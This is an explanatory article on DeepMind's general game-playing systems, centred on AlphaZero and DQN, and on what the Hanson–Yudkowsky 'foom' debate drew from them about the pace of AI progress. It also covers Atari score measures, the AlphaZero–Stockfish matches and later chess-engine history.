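# Single algorithms that master several domains: AlphaZero, MuZero, Agent57, Gato and what they show about the pace of AI

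## What it means for a game-playing system to be general

AlphaZero, MuZero, Agent57 and Gato are AI systems that DeepMind, a London research company owned by Google, presented between 2017 and 2022. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero plays the same three games and video games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. It learns how each game works without being given the rules. Agent57 plays 57 Atari games. Gato performs hundreds of tasks, including playing Atari games, holding conversations and controlling a robot arm. Their developers described them as steps towards more general AI, and others have cited them as evidence about how quickly AI as a whole will advance.

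AlphaZero's learning algorithm is general, but each trained version plays only one game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the algorithm to chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings and beat a leading program in each. AlphaZero's skill lies in a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and the team trained a separate one for each game. A Go position does not fit into the chess network, which takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares encoding the current position, recent ones and details such as castling rights, and assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves. The Go network takes in 17 grids of 19 by 19 and chooses among 362 moves.

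### Method, network and transfer

AlphaZero is called general because of its method, meaning the learning algorithm and its settings before any training. Using the same method to succeed in several domains, with a separate network for each, is one-method generality. Gato has one-network generality, because a single set of trained weights performs several tasks. Neither kind implies transfer, where training on some tasks makes a network better at a task outside its training, or quicker to learn it.

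A strong chess player who takes up shogi can reuse ideas such as the fork or the danger of an exposed king. AlphaZero's shogi network started from random weights and gained nothing from the 44 million games on which the chess network trained. Even a network that plays both games well might have learned them separately, with no benefit from one to the other, and only a test on a further game would show whether this was so. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates the cases in much the same way. It classes AlphaZero as reuse of an algorithm and Gato as sharing of weights, and it treats success in an unseen game as an additional test, because a new game can change what the actions mean and what the goal is, as well as how everything looks.

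The distinction matters for judging the pace of AI. Silver and colleagues point out that older chess programs cannot be applied to other problems without significant human effort. A method that carries over reduces that effort, so later domains should be mastered faster than earlier ones. A run of such successes could also be taken as a sign that AI capability in general will grow quickly. One objection is that a collection of narrow players is still narrow, even if the same method produced them all. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, which has a preface from 2020, Plaat (2026) cautiously describes the methods of game AI as having progressed from narrow towards "somewhat more general intelligence".

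How fast we should expect AI to progress depends on the kind of generality. One-method generality saves the designers' time, but every new domain still requires a full training run, which for AlphaZero took more than 5,000 specialised chips. The method also works only in domains that meet its requirements. AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game so that it can simulate moves and score finished games, and few problems outside board games have such rules. Transfer would reduce the learning needed for each new domain, which is closer to what people usually mean by general intelligence. One-method generality therefore supports a forecast about further domains of a similar form fairly directly, but a forecast about general capability needs additional premises.

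### Learning from reward

AlphaZero, MuZero and Agent57 all use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In the Atari game Pong, for example, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to get a ball past the opponent. The agent receives the screen image and picks an action. It gets a reward of +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time, but no instruction to hit the ball.

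A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in a given situation. A value is a prediction of the total reward still to come. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recorded the values that a trained network produced during a rally of Pong. While the ball was travelling towards the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7, presumably because there was still time to correct a wrong move. A moment later, "up" still had a high value, but "down" had dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball and lose the point. After the paddle hit the ball, the value rose until the ball reached the far edge, when the agent was about to receive a reward of 1. An agent can turn such values into a policy by choosing the action with the highest value.

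At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The agent improves them by comparing each prediction with a slightly better-informed one. After every action it computes a target:

target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest predicted value on the next screen

Suppose the network predicted 0.5 for "up", no point followed, and the best action on the next screen has a predicted value of 0.8. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to move the prediction for "up" in that situation a little towards 0.79. Over millions of such corrections, the predictions for earlier moves in a rally come to reflect the point they led to. To try out different actions, the agent begins by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames of training.

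The factor of 0.99 is the discount, which makes distant rewards count for less. This agent makes 15 decisions a second, so a point 100 decisions away is just under seven seconds away, and the agent values it at 0.37 of a point scored now. The discount is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that designers fix before training. Another is the learning rate, which controls how far each correction shifts the weights. Applying a method from Pong to another game means keeping the hyperparameters and discarding the weights.

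### Scores relative to a human

A game of Pong ends at 21 points, while scores in other Atari games run into the tens of thousands. To put them on one scale, Mnih and colleagues used the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random button-pressing earns 200 points in a game, the human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 950. The agent's normalized score is (950 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 75%, the threshold at which Mnih and colleagues counted an agent as broadly comparable with the human.

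That human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, so 100% can be far below the limit of human skill. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, concede that the baseline may understate what is possible, and judging by their figures, it seems to do so much more in some games than in others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so a perfect run reaches only 108% on this scale, whereas MuZero reached 27,469% in Beam Rider.

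A very high score in one game, such as Beam Rider, can dominate an average. An agent that scores 1,000% in one game and 0% in nine others has a mean of 100%, the same as an agent that exactly matches the human score in all ten. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below 0% as 0%. With the cap, the first agent averages 10% and the second still averages 100%. The capped score is clearly the better measure of breadth.

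### From Deep Blue to DQN

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, was about as far from general as a system can be. In *Deep Blue*, its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe 480 special-purpose chess chips. On each chip, an 8-by-8 array of logic, laid out like a chessboard, generated moves. Another part scored positions on more than 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces, king safety and rooks on the seventh rank. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and the team spent most of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning the scoring. They added some features to fix specific problems found in the Kasparov games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Very little of this work would have helped anyone build a Go program.

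Some researchers thought the field had drifted from its purpose. The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005, and Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in a paper of the same name, credit it with reviving interest in general approaches after a long run of highly specialised champions. Each program receives the rules of a game only at the start of a match, written in a formal logic. In noughts and crosses, for example, one rule is that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The program has a fixed time to analyse the rules and must then play. Its programmers cannot supply the equivalent of Deep Blue's 8,000 features because they do not know what the game will be. AAAI (2010), the scientific society behind the contest, announced that year's edition as a test on "previously unseen games".

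This is a demanding form of one-method generality because the method must work the first time it is applied to a game. It also requires a person to write out the complete rules beforehand. An agent that plays through a screen and a joystick has no such description.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012; journal version 2013) built the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform on which agents play Atari 2600 games, to test "general competency". They objected to the earlier practice of developing an algorithm on one or two problems and then reporting how well it did on those same problems. This practice encourages methods that suit only those problems, and it does not account for the expert effort needed to move to a new domain. They wanted domains that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent real settings, and created by an independent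 party so that experimenters could not bias the test towards their own methods. Atari games, which commercial studios had made for entertainment, met these criteria rather well. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own algorithms on five games and then tested them on 50 others, and no single method did well on all of them.

As the platform became popular, research groups used it in increasingly different ways. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) document in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* how much the groups' evaluation procedures differed, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

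The best-known early success on the platform was DQN (deep Q-network), the agent whose Pong values appear above. Researchers already knew that the kind of learning described there tends to become unstable when a neural network makes the predictions. Successive screens are nearly identical, so the network trains on long runs of almost identical examples, and each change to its weights also changes the targets. To reduce this instability, Mnih and colleagues had DQN store its most recent million frames and learn from random samples of them. DQN also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces only at intervals. Performance fell when they disabled either technique.

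DQN played 49 Atari games. It received the pixels, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left, but no information about what any action did. It beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 of the games and passed 75% of the human score on 29, including side-scrolling shooters, a boxing game and a car race. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel round the side and send the ball behind the wall. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning over long stretches of play. It also learned slowly, training on each game for about 38 days' worth of play, or some 200 million frames, while the human tester practised for two hours.

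In *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research account for general readers, DQN's developers wrote that it worked straight "out of the box" across all these games. That is fair, except that Mnih and colleagues chose the hyperparameters in an informal search on five of the games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider). They then held them fixed, so only the other 44 games test whether the settings carried over. Tuning on a game did not guarantee success in it, since Seaquest was among DQN's ten weakest results. During training, the team also cut every positive reward to at most 1 and every negative one to no less than −1, so that a single learning rate could serve games with very different scoring. As a result, DQN could not distinguish a large reward from a small one.

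The DQN team trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, with one output for every valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). DQN thus had one-method generality two years before AlphaZero, across a wider variety of games but at a much lower standard of play. The experiment did not test whether anything learned in one game was useful in another.

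## AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go with one method, 2017 to 2018

DQN picks each action from a single pass through its network, without looking ahead. The strongest chess and Go programs had always searched through possible continuations, and DeepMind's Go programs combined this search with neural networks. The first, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, published in *Nature* in October 2017, learned Go entirely from games against itself, a method called self-play. AlphaZero followed two months later. DeepMind had removed most of the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero and applied the rest to chess and shogi as well as Go.

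### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero's network takes in a position s and produces two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is the policy, which gives each move a probability, and v is the value, the predicted result of the game, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. AlphaZero improves on both with a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates promising lines of play and averages their values.

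Each simulation begins at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The algorithm adds the position to the tree and updates the average value of each move on the path that led there. It reverses the sign for the opponent's moves, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Earlier forms of the search judged a new position by playing random moves from it until the game ended. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a guide to an open-source version of the program, explains that the network's value estimate replaces these random games, while its policy steers the search towards likely moves.

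At every position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score of a move = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is how many of those visits continued with this move. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. C sets the size of this bonus and starts at 1.25, according to the settings that Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). The chess programmer Daniel Shawul discusses the bonus in *A Simple Alpha(Go) Zero Tutorial*.

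Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. The network gave move A a probability of 0.5 and move B a probability of 0.2. Of the simulations, 79 have gone through A, with an average value of 0.30, 9 through B, with an average value of 0.20, and the rest through other moves.

A: 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 80 = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38

B: 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 10 / 10 = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45

The search runs the next simulation on B even though A has the better average, because it has barely explored B. If that simulation returns a value of −0.5, B's average drops to 0.13 and its score to about 0.36, and the search goes back to A. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends more on the averages.

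During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move and counts how many pass through each option. If 600 go through move A, the search gives A a probability of 0.75. These probabilities, written π, form a second policy, which is usually better than the network's own because it takes into account positions further down the tree. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaZero picks moves at random in proportion to π so that the games vary. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the current position, because the search might otherwise never try a good move to which the network gave a low probability.

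When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game is now a training example with two targets, the search's visit shares π and the final result z. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's policy is from the search's. If the search split its visits 70 to 30 between two moves that the network had rated equally likely, this term is −(0.7 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.5), or 0.69. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities are also 70 to 30. The last term, in which c is 0.0001, penalises large weights to discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in its training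 data.

The loop improves play because the network learns to predict in one step what the search needed 800 simulations to work out. The next search uses the improved network and finds stronger moves. Early in training, the only reliable information comes from finished games, so the network presumably learns to judge positions near the end of a game first, then the earlier positions that lead to them.

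### What changed from AlphaGo Zero, and what still varied by game

AlphaGo Zero already trained this way, but it had several features that suited only Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and picked one at random each time its network evaluated a position during search. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero therefore does not use symmetry in any game, including Go.

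After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero also tested the new network against the previous best. The new network took over generating games only if it won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero drops this test and continually updates a single network. The developers tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automated procedure, whereas AlphaZero uses the same settings for all three games with few exceptions. AlphaZero also predicts the expected result of a game, which allows for draws, instead of the probability of a win.

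Each game had its own rules and its own separately trained network. The following also differed by game. The learning rates and game lengths come from the settings Lai posted in 2018.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input grids | 119 of 8 × 8 | 362 of 9 × 9 | 17 of 19 × 19 |
| Conceivable moves | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Noise setting (α) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
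| Maximum game length in moves | 512 | 512 | 722 |

The noise setting is smaller for games with more legal moves, and a smaller setting concentrates the noise on fewer moves. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues called the noise the only exception to their shared settings. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the version Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* a year later, lists the learning-rate schedule as a second exception.

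None of these differences gives the program knowledge of how to play well. The move encoding doesn't seem to have needed careful design. When the team replaced the grid-shaped encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list like the one for Go, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

### The 2017 results and the argument over Stockfish

In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Like Deep Blue, Stockfish scored positions on features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and trapped pieces. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides choose their best moves and skips lines that cannot affect the decision. In shogi, AlphaZero played Elmo, the 2017 computer world champion, which used a similar design.

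For each game, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated self-play games while 64 newer ones trained the network. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours, Elmo after less than 2, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after 8. The full chess run took nine hours. These times depended on the hardware as much as the method, since one chip would need more than two years to do what 5,000 chips did in four hours.

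AlphaZero then played three matches of 100 games each, at one minute per move. Against Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, and 25 of its wins came with the white pieces. It beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

AlphaZero achieved this while searching far fewer positions, about 80,000 per second in chess compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Its network was slow but much better at picking out the lines worth examining. Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero benefits from averaging its evaluations over many positions. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and such errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest one through to the final decision.

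The chess match drew immediate criticism. According to the chess news site chess24, critics said DeepMind had crippled Stockfish by giving it only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, running it on an unusual number of processor cores, and fixing its time at one minute per move. The fixed time mattered because Stockfish normally spends longer on positions that need it. Others complained that AlphaZero had played on a "supercomputer", according to ChessBase. Stockfish also had no opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. The critics implied that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions.

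The *Science* paper of December 2018 reported a new match of 1,000 games that addressed most of these objections. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the TCEC championship, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero still won the match, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. If a draw counts as half a point, it scored 57%, down from 64% in 2017. The critics were probably right that the 2017 conditions had favored AlphaZero.

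Silver and colleagues also ran matches from common human openings and the TCEC's starting positions, and against a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match. According to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish with the book finally won a substantial number of games as White. Part of the reason may be that AlphaZero randomised some of its opening moves to avoid repeated games, which Silver and colleagues say led to some losses.

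The complaint about hardware is harder to settle because Stockfish couldn't use AlphaZero's chips, and AlphaZero would have been very slow on Stockfish's. AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs, each roughly as fast for this purpose as a high-end graphics card of the time. The most useful evidence is a match that AlphaZero won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. An advantage in raw computing power would therefore have to be very large to explain the result. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo with equal time and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

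The Go match instead measured how much strength was lost by making the method more general. AlphaZero won 61% of the games against AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Zero had used symmetry to get eight times as much training data from its games. The more general method therefore seems to have been no weaker in this case. However, both programs had trained for 700,000 steps, and AlphaZero did not face the later version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 3.1 million. Training for Go also took longer in the *Science* version than in the preprint, 13 days instead of 34 hours, and AlphaZero passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 30 hours instead of 8.

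DeepMind did not release the program or its networks. When Shawul asked for them in the *Alphazero news* thread, Lai answered that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems to release, and that the published pseudocode was enough for others to replicate the algorithm. Programmers replicated it in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns chess by essentially the same method.

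### Marcus's objection

While Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued over what AlphaGo Zero implied for the speed of AI progress, the psychologist Gary Marcus questioned how much of its skill was really learned. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats any mind or program as the product of four ingredients:

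cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

These are its built-in algorithms (a), its built-in ways of representing things (r), its built-in knowledge (k) and its experience (e). A true blank slate would have no r or k, and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have much more built in. Programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it occurs.

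Marcus compares this with DQN, which had no rules, no representation designed for a particular game and no tree search. He thinks it plausible that DQN could not have mastered Go without changes, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its superiority to the additional structure. On this view, the results support building in the right things, nearly the opposite of the lesson DeepMind drew. He also suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go and did not report the failure, but offers no evidence.

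Marcus correctly describes what DeepMind built in, and Silver and colleagues list much of it under the heading "Domain Knowledge". The best reply is that most of this structure is the same for all three games. Tree search isn't specific to chess or Go. Convolution suits Go well but chess rather badly, since a pawn promotes only at the far end of the board and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used the same kind of network for both games and won at both. Marcus also says that leaving the symmetry device out of the chess program was a choice presumably based on knowledge of chess. But the team also left it out of AlphaZero's Go program, where it would have been useful.

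How quickly AI spreads to new domains depends heavily on whether designers can supply such structure once or must supply it again for each domain. Deep Blue's thousands of features were specific to chess and would have had to be replaced for another game. AlphaZero used the same tree search for every game, and only the rules and encodings had to be redone. By that standard AlphaZero is a real advance in generality, even though it still relied on a lot of built-in structure.

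Marcus also questioned how widely the method applies, which this reply does not address. He accepted that AlphaZero's machinery might well be enough for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games". In such games both players see everything, one side's gain is the other's loss, chance plays no part, and play proceeds in separate moves. The results did not show that the same machinery would work elsewhere. The poker program DeepStack needed a different set of built-in structures, and the board game Diplomacy requires players to form coalitions and judge each other's intentions. Marcus expected different kinds of task to need different machinery, so a system that could handle all of them would need many built-in parts.

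He also points to how narrow each trained network is. Without new training, AlphaZero's Go network could not report whether Black has more stones, play on a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose, all of which a human player can do. In *AlphaZero*, a DeepMind post for general readers, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) also acknowledge that AI systems often fail at even slightly modified tasks, and they extend their claim only to "potentially any perfect information game". MuZero later did without built-in rules but kept the tree search.

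### What happened to chess engines

For a while, it seemed the general method might replace the specialised one in chess. Leela Chess Zero won Season 17 of the TCEC and beat Stockfish again in spring 2020 (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, 2020). But its lead was narrow, and Stockfish, still using its handcrafted scoring, won the Season 18 rematch by 53.5 to 46.5 (*The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*).

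In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type that shogi programmers had invented. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the network scores positions in place of the handcrafted features, and the engine uses those scores in the same alpha-beta search as before. A single chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. This makes the network fast enough to run on ordinary processors and evaluate tens of millions of positions per second. The network learned from Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions, made by searching to moderate depth, rather than through AlphaZero's self-play loop.

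The Stockfish team reported that version 12, the first with NNUE, would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. The developers removed the handcrafted scoring in version 16.1. The strongest chess program still used alpha-beta search, but it no longer scored positions by features that experts had chosen, which was the part of Deep Blue's design that had taken its builders the most effort.

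Specialised engines now lead in chess. Stockfish won all twelve TCEC seasons from 18 to 29, and Leela was runner-up in ten of the first eleven. In the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with a small, fast network.

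Leela is not far behind. A participant in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) points out that it scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding league stage, though over only a few games. Independent ratings also place it close to the leaders in Fischer Random chess, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, puts Reckless at 4,101 points, Stockfish 18 at 4,093 and Leela at 4,080. Leela's margin of error is 21 points. The gaps are too small to establish an order among the three engines.

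Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's success called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess. The later history suggests that handcrafted evaluation of positions limited the old Stockfish more than its search did. Stockfish retook the TCEC title from Leela before it had a neural network, but it became much stronger when its developers added one to evaluate positions and kept alpha-beta search. A general method reached the top level of chess within hours of training, and developers of specialist engines have since stayed ahead of it by combining learned evaluation with their knowledge of chess and of their hardware.

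The developers of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, drew on the general method. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions and used a strong Leela network to score every one.

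## The first arguments over what a general method shows, 2016 to 2019

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 revived a 2008 dispute between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They had argued online about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool whose costs would soon be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would make an investor give such a plan even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on a par with the invention of animal or human brains.

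Both had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Neither thought a Go program came close to that. They disagreed about whether the program was still evidence of how AGI would arrive, either suddenly from one team with a good design or gradually from the work of many.

### Hanson on the scope of a Go program

Around the time of the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the progress in Go had confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied the same month. His argument runs roughly as follows:

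1. Most of the value of products, including software, comes from many small improvements. Big jumps are rare.
2. A big jump can transform one product, but a national economy contains so many products that no single innovation changes it much.
3. AGI would have to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope is like that of a nation. A Go program has the scope of one product.
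4. So a sudden success at Go by a small team fits the usual pattern, and gives little reason to expect a small team to produce AGI suddenly.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 products of equal value. An innovation that doubles the value of one product adds 0.1% to the total, but one that doubles the value of 300 products adds 30%. The argument depends on how widely a single innovation can apply. Hanson accepted that some innovations are more general than others, but saw no sign that AI software was unusual in this respect. He asked those who disagreed to compile a dataset of software projects and innovations, and to show that some group of AI programs had clearly larger and more general jumps than the rest. He didn't rule foom out, but he thought it got too much attention for its importance.

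The third premise is the weak point, because it infers how people would have to build AGI from what AGI could do. An economy is broad because millions of people each know different things. A computer system might instead become broad by applying one learning method to many kinds of experience. A better method would then improve all of its abilities at once. A single method that works in many domains is direct evidence on whether this is possible, but the AlphaGo of 2016 had played only Go. Hanson's dataset would have been useful, but it could not have contained any software close to AGI. Using it to forecast AGI would have required assuming that AGI would resemble the software in the dataset, which Yudkowsky denied.

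### Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, gave Yudkowsky a better example. It started with only the rules of Go and beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0, according to the summary *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Within days, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side of the debate (*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, 2017).

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to mean that an AI system's basic design, or "architecture", mattered less than knowledge of each domain and specialised components from many companies. If so, a program should play much worse without centuries of human Go knowledge, and no laboratory should be able to get far ahead of the others. But DeepMind had discarded all the human games, merged two neural networks into one, and had a stronger player after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky concluded that architecture mattered more than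 accumulated knowledge.

He also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Most of his 2008 case for foom had concerned AI systems that improve themselves, but this very fast gain had come from people improving and simplifying a design.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo clearly wasn't a general AI. But he argued that if progress were going to be slow and domain-specific even for systems with human-like generality, it should hardly be as fast as AlphaGo's for systems without it. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

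Parts of his description are too generous. AlphaGo Zero was not "built entirely out of neural nets", because it kept the tree search that Marcus emphasised. The four specialised chips that Yudkowsky mentions were enough to play a game, but training took far more computing power. AlphaZero, which learned in much the same way, used 5,000 chips to generate its training games.

His point about human knowledge holds up better. In about half of positions, AlphaGo Zero's trained network chose the same move as a human professional. Some of those moves were probably obvious, but the figure suggests that the program rediscovered much of what professionals knew. So human Go knowledge was often right, even though DeepMind didn't need to use it.

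AlphaGo Zero could learn so quickly because a computer can play Go against itself millions of times and score every game correctly. Yudkowsky expected this objection, and replied that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He thought Hanson's side could fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker cannot pick up quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. I think the claim is more defensible than he allows. AlphaGo Zero showed how quickly a program can work out the consequences of rules it already has. The effects of a new drug do not follow from any rules we could give a program, and a clinical trial takes the same time however fast the program thinks.

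Even AlphaGo Zero's learning speed depends on the measure, since it learned much faster than a person in calendar time but much more slowly per game. One reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player, at two games a day for 60 years, would play about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, or more than 110 lifetimes' worth. But the same reader estimated that all Go players in history had played about 5 trillion games, and concluded that the program was a million times more efficient than civilisation. Other readers objected that people learn Go largely by solving problems and discussing games, so the number of games they play is a poor measure of how they improve.

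### What AlphaZero added

AlphaGo Zero played only Go, so in October 2017 nobody outside DeepMind knew whether its method would work elsewhere. Two readers debated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One expected the method to work for chess with almost no changes. The other, writing as gjm, doubted it. A chess program can learn much of what it needs about a position by quickly adding up the pieces, and then look many moves ahead. gjm argued that a large neural network would slow this down too much. Giraffe, an earlier chess program based on a neural network, had been much weaker than the fast conventional ones.

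AlphaZero's results came out about seven weeks later. The sceptic called them impressive but suspected that the hardware explained them. By a rough estimate, AlphaZero had 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, which is about twelve doublings. If each doubling adds 20 rating points, the same power would have made Stockfish about 240 points stronger, enough to score about 80% against Stockfish on its original hardware. AlphaZero had scored 64%. On these numbers, chess programs might still have been better off without a neural network. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2017, but it was proved wrong in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network and the program became much stronger on ordinary processors.

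AlphaZero helped Yudkowsky's case by showing that the method did not rely on anything peculiar to Go. It also showed that the method did not need human knowledge of chess or shogi, including decades of work on chess programs. It weakened Hanson's case much less, because chess, shogi and Go are closely related games, and mastering all three is a very small step towards the range of tasks in an economy. AlphaZero did not give one laboratory a permanent lead in chess, since volunteers reproduced the method in Leela Chess Zero and won the TCEC title with it. But DeepMind had published the algorithm, so this is little evidence of how long a secret lead would last.

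### Hanson's second reply

Hanson answered the AlphaGo Zero argument in October 2017, before AlphaZero, this time focusing more on tools than on economies. He argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms order lists far faster than people can, and linear regression finds trends in data that people would miss. He thought AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity, so he concluded that even the last tool needed for AGI would not let its inventors overtake the world.

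He also compared the discovery of a big tool to a big terrorist attack. An attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, and each day without one is weak evidence that they are not. Suppose one theory gives a 50% chance of a major new AI tool in any year, and another gives 25%. A year with a new tool favours the first theory by 2 to 1. A year without one favours the second by 75 to 50, or 1.5 to 1. After one year with a new tool and three without, the evidence favours the second theory by about 1.7 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 2), even though the most recent news seemed to support the first.

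This is a good reason not to change one's mind much over a single program. Hanson's treatment of all tools as equal is less convincing. A sorting algorithm does one job, whereas AlphaGo Zero's learning method produced something that engineers had previously assembled by hand from many parts, and AlphaZero did this again in two more games. A learning method can therefore reduce the complexity that Hanson relied on. To decide between the two sides, we would need to know whether AI systems keep becoming more capable and broader over many years without becoming more complicated, which one program can't establish.

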